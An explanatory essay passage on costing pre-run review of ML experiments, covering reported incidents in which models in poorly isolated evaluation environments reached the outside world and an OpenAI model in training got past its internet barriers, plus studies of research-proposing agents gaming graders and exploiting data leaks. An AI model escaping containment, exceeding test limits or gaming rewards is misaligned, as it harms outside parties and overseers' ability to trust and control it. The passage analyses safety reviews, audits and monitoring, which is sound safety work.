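The first search gives a rough estimate of *h*, six runs in 141,006 or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, reviewing every run at $59.50 each and preventing half of the harm would pay only if the average incident did more than $2.8 million of damage. But many runs share an environment, and a single review that covers 1,000 of them pays once the average incident does more than $2,800 of damage. The true chance was also much higher in the faulty environments than in the sound ones. Four of the six runs, for instance, came from a single evaluation and reached the same organisation.

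A colleague who only read the plan would probably have missed that the environment had internet access, since according to the plan it had none. Trying to open an outside web page from inside the environment could have exposed the problem in seconds. This test is a control, because the page should not load if the environment is sealed. A failed attempt proves only that one route is closed, so the check should cover every route anyone can think of. Anthropic thinks that carefully checking all internet access beforehand and monitoring the runs would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

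In August, Anthropic asked its partners to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed. They were to let the model try to get out first, under close human supervision and preferably inside a second sealed environment. Anthropic also asked them to confirm that each task has a solution, because an agent given an impossible task often looks for another way to complete it and may go beyond the limits of the test. This design flaw would at worst waste a spam-filter run, but with an agent it makes harm outside the test more likely.

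In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure. After a longer investigation, it placed more of the blame on the models, concluding that they had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

### Waiting when damage is permanent

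Someone who can undo a mistake can reasonably act first and learn from the result. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied choices that can't be undone in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered natural land that somebody could develop now, later or never, when nobody yet knows how valuable it would be to leave it wild.

Suppose building in a wild valley would earn its owner $8 million in the first decade. In the second decade, it would earn another $10 million if the wild valley turned out to be worth little, or lose $20 million if it turned out to be precious. The two are equally likely, so the second decade brings an average loss of $5 million, and building now is worth $3 million overall, which is better than never building. But if the owner waits ten years, finds out what the valley is worth, and builds only if it is worth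 little, she earns $5 million on average, $2 million more than if she builds now.

If she could restore the valley at no cost, she would build at once and tear the buildings down if necessary, for an average of $13 million. Waiting has a benefit only because building is permanent. Arrow and Fisher called this benefit quasi-option value and showed that it exists even for someone who doesn't dislike risk.

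The advice to run first and look afterwards depends on the researcher being able to undo any damage, like the owner who can restore the valley. When the damage could be permanent, the researcher has a reason to learn more before the run. But waiting helps only if somebody learns something in the meantime. If the owner knew no more about the valley after ten years, she still wouldn't build, and she would have lost the $3 million that building at once was worth on average.

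A team can learn from small, contained runs while a larger one waits. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained smaller models and tested their behaviour and its own safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Like the pilot runs described earlier, these smaller runs were meant to show whether the large run would work, but they were also meant to show whether it would be safe.

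### Safety cases before training

On 20 September 2026, after weeks of this work, an OpenAI model in training got past the barriers between it and the internet through a gap in their configuration. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, says OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The careful preparation had evidently not raised *s*₃ to 1.

Eight days after the incident, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argues that structured safety documents "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run", where "frontier" refers to the most capable models. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given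 context. Other industries where accidents can kill people already use safety cases. OpenAI calls them an aspiration and doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜 describes how the review would work. The team responsible for a run would explain how it trains the model to behave, keeps it contained and monitors it. Someone from another team would then write a dissent identifying flaws in the argument, and the training team would have to reply. Asking a reviewer to look for flaws seems sensible, since some models in *Tampered ML* found more flaws when told that there was one to find. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would each have a veto.

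If several reviewers can each veto a run, they catch more problems but also stop more safe runs. If three reviewers each independently notice half of the dangerous runs, together they stop 87.5 per cent of them. If each also wrongly stops one safe run in twenty, they stop about 14 per cent of the safe ones. In practice the reviewers read the same documents and would tend to make the same mistakes, so both figures would be lower.

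The guidelines also cover problems that the review misses. If nobody responds to a high-priority alarm in time, the run stops automatically, and if someone finds a new weakness that undermines the safety case, a plan for pausing every affected run takes effect. These measures reduce *H* instead of *h*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and from there to the public. No published figures show how many dangerous runs such reviews catch, so *s*₃ remains a guess.

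### Why not review everything?

Mandatory review delays harmless experiments along with dangerous ones. OpenAI said that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing as the work being monitored. If 10,000 GPUs at $3 an hour stood idle for 11 days, the pause would cost about $7.9 million. A pause that halved the chance of a $1 billion accident would be worth that cost only if the initial chance was at least 1.6 per cent.

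Too much reviewing may also make the reviews worse. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them, and a person had to resolve every warning from its automatic monitors. It froze all changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments in use. Even so, human reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training. The company does not say that overwork caused these mistakes, but having to review hundreds of harmless plans as well would probably not have helped.

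The usual answer is to check every plan briefly and fully review only the risky ones. Suppose a group plans 1,000 experiments, of which 20 give an AI agent tools that could affect the outside world. Each of those 20 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $1 million of damage, and a review would halve the expected damage. Reviewing all 1,000 plans costs $59,500 and prevents $10,000 of expected damage. Spending a minute on each plan to find the risky 20, and then reviewing only those, costs about $3,170 and prevents the same amount of damage.

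A group has to sort its experiments by possible harm, not by cost. The 20 risky experiments may be among the cheapest, and a group that reviewed only its 20 most expensive runs might miss them all. Something similar happened at Anthropic, which had begun in April a large effort to strengthen its security. The company admits that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where the incidents took place.

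Existing policies use tiers of this kind. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) prioritizes abilities that could cause severe harm, and one of its criteria is that the harm would be instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers of less advanced models, starts with preliminary tests that need few resources.

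Agreeing on what to measure is harder. OpenAI later proposed requiring companies to show adequate safeguards before a model crosses a set level of ability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the levels would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether an experiment connects the model to anything it could damage.

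The person sorting the plans can also misjudge which experiments are harmless. Anthropic notes that a cybersecurity test may look low-risk because all its targets are fictional. They should therefore ask what the model could do if the isolation failed. By that standard, a test that asks a capable model to break into computers belongs in the top tier, even if the plan is to run it without internet access.

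## Training AI systems to design experiments: reward from judges or from runs

A company that trains an AI system to propose better experiments has to decide whether each of thousands of practice proposals is good. It can judge the plan or run the experiment. The researcher with the spam filter faced the same choice, but in training each assessment also affects what the system proposes next.

The usual method is reinforcement learning. The model writes a proposal and receives a number called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-reward proposals more likely. In a common version called GRPO, the model writes several proposals for the same problem, and the program compares each reward with the group's average. If four proposals get rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the last becomes more likely, the first becomes less likely, and the other two stay about the same.

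Suppose training takes 68 rounds of 128 proposals, about 8,700 in total, and each proposal takes 25 minutes to run on eight GPUs. Running them all would cost about $72,500 at $2.50 per GPU-hour. Having a person review each for half an hour would cost about $518,000. Having a language model review them, at the earlier estimate of 9 cents per review, would cost about $780.

### Grading plans against a rubric

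In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter language model to write research plans, but never ran any of the plans. The model's rewards came from rubrics, which list what a good answer must contain.

A language model wrote the rubrics from published papers. For each paper, it described problems the researchers had faced and listed 15 requirements for a good plan to solve each one. A second model cut each list to ten and kept the best problem from each paper, which produced 6,872 training problems in machine learning. One is to find a way to improve the documentation that language models read before using software tools. Some of its requirements repeat conditions stated in the problem, such as full automation. Others come from the paper's own solution, such as the requirement that the method work out when to stop revising.

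The grader was a copy of the model from before training. It could see the rubric and a reference solution, which the plan writer could not, so grading was easier than writing. The grader checked the part of the plan relevant to each requirement against seven general guidelines, such as being specific, overlooking no flaws and not wasting effort. It listed any guidelines that part broke, and counted the requirement as met only if there were none. A plan that met seven requirements out of ten earned 0.7, and a plan of more than 750 words lost one point. Without that limit, plans had grown much longer during training.

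Twenty-five machine learning experts then compared plans from before training with plans from after it, on 100 new problems. Three experts compared the plans for each problem and had 45 minutes for each comparison.

| What the experts compared | Share preferring the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Meeting the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Soundness, such as checking for confounders | 72.5% |
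| Likely research results | 73.4% |
| Clarity about what to do | 43.7% |
| Feasibility without needless complexity | 36.4% |

The average overall score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The improvement in soundness matters most here, because a run's score does not measure it. The figure for likely results is only the experts' forecast, because nobody carried out the plans.

A grader can also supply rewards where trial and error would be unethical. Goel and colleagues trained another version on medical problems, and three stronger language models scored its plans higher than those of the untrained model.

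The weakness of this method is that the model learns to write plans that score well with its grader, whether or not they are better plans. To check for this, Goel and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, grade the plans too. After about 120 training steps, the original grader's scores kept rising but Sonnet 4's no longer rose with them. The later plans contained superfluous details, which may have inflated the original grader's scores. The original grader also rated the plans as increasingly economical, while Sonnet 4 rated them as less so. The experts' low marks for feasibility suggest that they agreed with Sonnet 4, even though the plans they saw came from step 100, before the overall scores diverged.

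Random grading errors do less harm than a judge's consistent preference for detail. Random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of proposals, but the model can learn to exploit a consistent preference.

### Rewarding real runs

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, based rewards on the results of runs instead. In the first of two tasks, a language model proposed changes to a program from the NanoGPT speedrun. Each changed program trained a small model for 25 minutes on eight GPUs, and the reward was 1 divided by the validation loss, a measure of error. In the second, the proposals were changes to a program that uses GRPO to teach a small model mathematics, and the reward was that model's accuracy on validation problems. A language model wrote the code for each idea, and ideas whose code failed received no reward.

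Si and colleagues compared two ways of using these results. One was evolutionary search, which leaves the proposing model unchanged. In each round, the model receives earlier ideas that beat the original program and proposes new combinations of them, along with some completely new ideas. Within ten rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised accuracy in mathematics from 48.0 to 69.4 per cent. The best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment reached 68.8. The search tried about 500 ideas on the same validation problems, so its small lead over the student may be luck. On the speedrun task, Claude Opus 4.5 cut the time needed to reach a fixed loss from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but human contributors had already cut it to about 2.1.

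The other way was reinforcement learning. They trained the same family of 30-billion-parameter models that Goel and colleagues used, and this raised the average reward but not the highest reward.

| | Mathematics task | Speedrun task |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward at the start | 0.253 | 0.194 |
| Average reward after training | 0.343 (40 rounds) | 0.246 (68 rounds) |
| Highest reward in each round | no clear rise | no clear rise |
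| Reward for leaving the program unchanged | 0.480 | 0.307 |

Even after training, the average proposal scored lower than making no change, partly because failed code counted as zero. The share of speedrun ideas that worked rose from 63 to 80 per cent. If every working idea had only matched the original program, that rise alone would have lifted the average reward from 0.194 to 0.246. The model could therefore have achieved the whole improvement by proposing changes that were easier to code.

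Other evidence supports this. Proposals that followed longer reasoning failed more often, and the model's reasoning became much shorter during training. The number of speedrun proposals that made one of two simple changes rose from 51 of 128 at the start to 119 of 128 by the end. These changes were swapping one method of rescaling a network's internal signals for another and averaging recent checkpoints. Si and colleagues tried rewarding longer reasoning, penalising repetition and showing the model earlier results, but saw no clear gains in the first rounds.

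Less variety can make the best idea worse even while the average improves. Suppose the gains from 100 ideas average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so that the best is about 2.5. If training raises the average to 0.5 but cuts the standard deviation to 0.4, the best falls to about 1.5, which leaves a researcher who will use only the best idea worse off.

Rewards from runs also encouraged at least one silent flaw. A language model learns by predicting the next token, and several times during development, proposed changes gave it access to tokens it was supposed to predict, which lowered the loss and so raised the reward. Si and colleagues responded by freezing the evaluation settings and making the final test reveal one token at a time. On the mathematics task, they kept the validation code in a file that the coding model could not open. Each of these protections depended on someone recognising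 the problem, because the reward alone could not distinguish a leak from a real improvement.

### Forecasts in place of runs

A language model can write many proposals at once, but each run needs its own share of a machine. In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced most runs with forecasts, a method they call WMRL. They trained agents to write programs for machine learning competitions. A fixed copy of the same language model read each program and forecast its score, and this forecast served as the reward.

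The table gives the compute used in training and the average percentile each agent reached on competition leaderboards. The two percentiles in each cell are for MLE-Dojo and DSBench, two sets of competitions the agents had not trained on.

| Source of the reward | 4-billion-parameter agent: GPU-hours | Percentiles | 9-billion-parameter agent: GPU-hours | Percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 7.3 and 17.1 | – | 9.6 and 23.9 |
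| Real runs | 883 | 15.2 and 25.7 | 1,174 | 18.8 and 31.2 |
| Forecasts alone | 269 | 12.9 and 23.1 | 330 | 16.1 and 28.0 |
| Forecasts corrected with some real runs | 286 | 16.4 and 28.8 | 349 | 21.6 and 32.8 |

Forecasts alone used about 70 per cent less computing than real runs and gave 56 to 71 per cent of the improvement. The corrected version used real runs for about a tenth of the groups of proposals but did better than real runs throughout. Part of this lead may come from combining two noisy measurements, which can give a more reliable one than either alone, but differences of one to three points may also be partly luck.

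Yang and colleagues explain the corrections by splitting a forecast score into the true score, a bias and random noise:

forecast = *r* + *b* + ξ.

If *B* is the largest bias and σ is the largest standard deviation of the noise, then under their assumptions the gap between the trained agent's average score and the best achievable one is at most

ε(*T*) + O(*B*²) + O(σ²),

where ε(*T*) is the limit for training on real runs, and O(*B*²) means a term that grows in proportion to *B*². Making smaller adjustments at each step reduces the effect of noise, but neither smaller steps nor longer training reduces the *B*² term. This is the mathematical version of the trouble with a grader that likes detail.

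The first correction reduces the bias. Yang and colleagues obtained both forecasts and real scores for about a tenth of the groups, and fitted a rising curve that converts forecasts into real scores. If programs with a forecast of 0.6 really score 0.5 on average, the curve lowers the forecast to 0.5. The second correction gives real scores more weight than forecasts, about twice as much at first and more if the forecasts get worse. When the same number of real runs was added without either correction, the agents did worse than those trained on real runs alone in all four comparisons.

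A rising curve can correct the underestimates of large changes described in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, but it can't reverse the order of two programs. If the forecaster consistently ranks a worse program above a better one, the mistake remains. The proof that training eventually removes the bias assumes that the forecaster makes no such consistent mistakes. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) reports that such forecasts rank about 60 per cent of pairs correctly, although some of the errors may be random. It proposes training a separate predictor on the outcomes of real runs to judge directly which program will do better. An agent then uses that predictor to choose programs, but does not learn from it.

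Records of real runs also improve later forecasts. When Wang and colleagues let a forecaster choose 24 new experiments in one setting, the best gain was 15.8 per cent higher when the forecaster started with such records than without them.

Other groups have taken up the idea of training on forecasts. *DSWorld* reports that its system for predicting the results of data science programs makes training 14 times faster. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents* (2026) argues for using predicted outcomes in robotics and science as well as machine learning.

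### How training spreads a flaw

Basing the reward on runs rewards any leak that raises the score. An accurate forecast of the score has the same problem. Opus 5.5, for example, correctly predicted a large gain from the pizza column, which was a leak. A judge might recognise the leak and reject the proposal, but could also reject a good idea or favour a bad one that sounds thorough.

In a single experiment, such an error does its damage once. In the earlier example of flawed winners, flawed designs passed the threshold ten times as often as sound ones. Now suppose that training makes the next batch of proposals resemble those winners, and then selects again. If *R* is the flawed designs' pass rate divided by the sound designs', the odds of a flaw after *k* rounds are

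starting odds × *R*^*k*.

With *R* = 10, the odds that a proposal is flawed rise from 1:9 to 10:9, 100:9 and 1,000:9 over three rounds, so the share of flawed proposals rises from 10 per cent to 53, 92 and 99 per cent.

Real training changes the model more gradually. In Si and colleagues' speedrun experiment, the odds that a proposal was one of the two simple changes rose from 51:77 to 119:9 over 68 rounds, which is about a twentyfold increase, or 4.5 per cent per round. The changes were not flaws, but a leak with the same advantage would spread at the same rate. Starting from one proposal in 100, it would make up half of all proposals after about 104 rounds.

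The loss from a false result, *L* in the break-even rule, is therefore larger in training. A researcher who finds a leak in one experiment can discard that result. If a model has learned to propose experiments with leaks, discarding the results does not undo that learning, and the model may propose more of them on problems where nobody has thought to check for leaks.

Rewards from runs can also discourage useful experiments. A sound test that shows no gain may save a researcher weeks of work on a bad idea, but it gets less reward than a test that raises the score. A judge could reward the sound test for answering an important question.

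### Combining runs, judges and audits

One suggestion is to score each proposed experiment by running it, have a language model judge whether the result would mean anything, and have a person audit a sample of the proposals with the highest rewards.

The judge's verdict has to matter enough. If it subtracts 5 points for a leak that adds 10, the leak still pays. Suppose instead that a rejected proposal earns nothing. If the judge catches a share *s* of flawed designs and wrongly rejects a share *f* of sound ones, the flawed designs' advantage becomes

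*R*(1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*).

The flaw spreads if this advantage is above 1. With *R* = 10, a judge who catches half the flaws and wrongly rejects a fifth of the sound designs reduces the advantage only to 6.25. Luo and colleagues' checker, which found 78 per cent of faults with 30 per cent false alarms when it had logs and code, would leave an advantage of about 3.1. A judge who wrongly rejects a fifth of the sound designs would have to catch more than 92 per cent of the flaws to stop them spreading.

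*R* is much smaller if the reward is the score itself rather than a fixed reward for passing a threshold. If a leak raises accuracy from 81 to 91 per cent, *R* is 91/81, or 1.12, and the same judge would need to catch only about 29 per cent of the leaks. But the model then loses 81 points when a plan is rejected, while a good idea might gain it one. It would learn mainly to avoid rejection, which it could do by writing sounder plans or by hiding flaws from the judge.

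An average figure for *s* can also be misleading. Suppose a judge catches every leak caused by how the data are split, but none caused by a column that reveals the answer. If the two kinds are equally common, *s* starts at 50 per cent. Training soon eliminates the first kind, and *s* falls to zero because the judge catches none of the leaks that remain.

The audits are meant to find those. If a share *q* of high-reward proposals have a flaw, and the auditor recognises it half the time, the chance of finding it in *n* audits is

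1 − (1 − *q*/2)^*n*.

When *q* is 10 per cent, ten audits have a 40 per cent chance of finding the flaw, and this rises to 94 per cent once the flaw has spread to half of the high-reward proposals. So even a few audits have a good chance of finding a flaw that training has made common, provided the auditor can recognise it. One half-hour audit in each of 68 rounds would cost about $4,050, less than 6 per cent of the $72,500 for the runs.

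When an auditor finds a flaw, canceling one reward is not enough. The developers can also correct the scoring program and return to a checkpoint from before the flaw spread, as Anthropic did in the case described earlier.

The evidence supports parts of this proposal. Yang and colleagues' real runs audited the forecasts, and the plain mixture's poor results suggest that audit findings should also be used to correct the other rewards. But those runs checked only whether the forecast score was right, so a leak that raised the real score would have gone undetected. In Goel and colleagues' study, a second grader detected that the model was learning to exploit the first, which suggests that the auditor and the judge should be different models. Neither study tests how well a judge's veto would stop silent flaws when the rewards come from runs.

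Si and colleagues' protections against leaks are evidence for reviewing the scoring program before training starts, because every proposal in the training depends on that program. A half-hour review at $59.50 costs less than a cent per proposal when spread over 8,700 proposals, and any leak it catches can be fixed before training rewards a proposal for using it.
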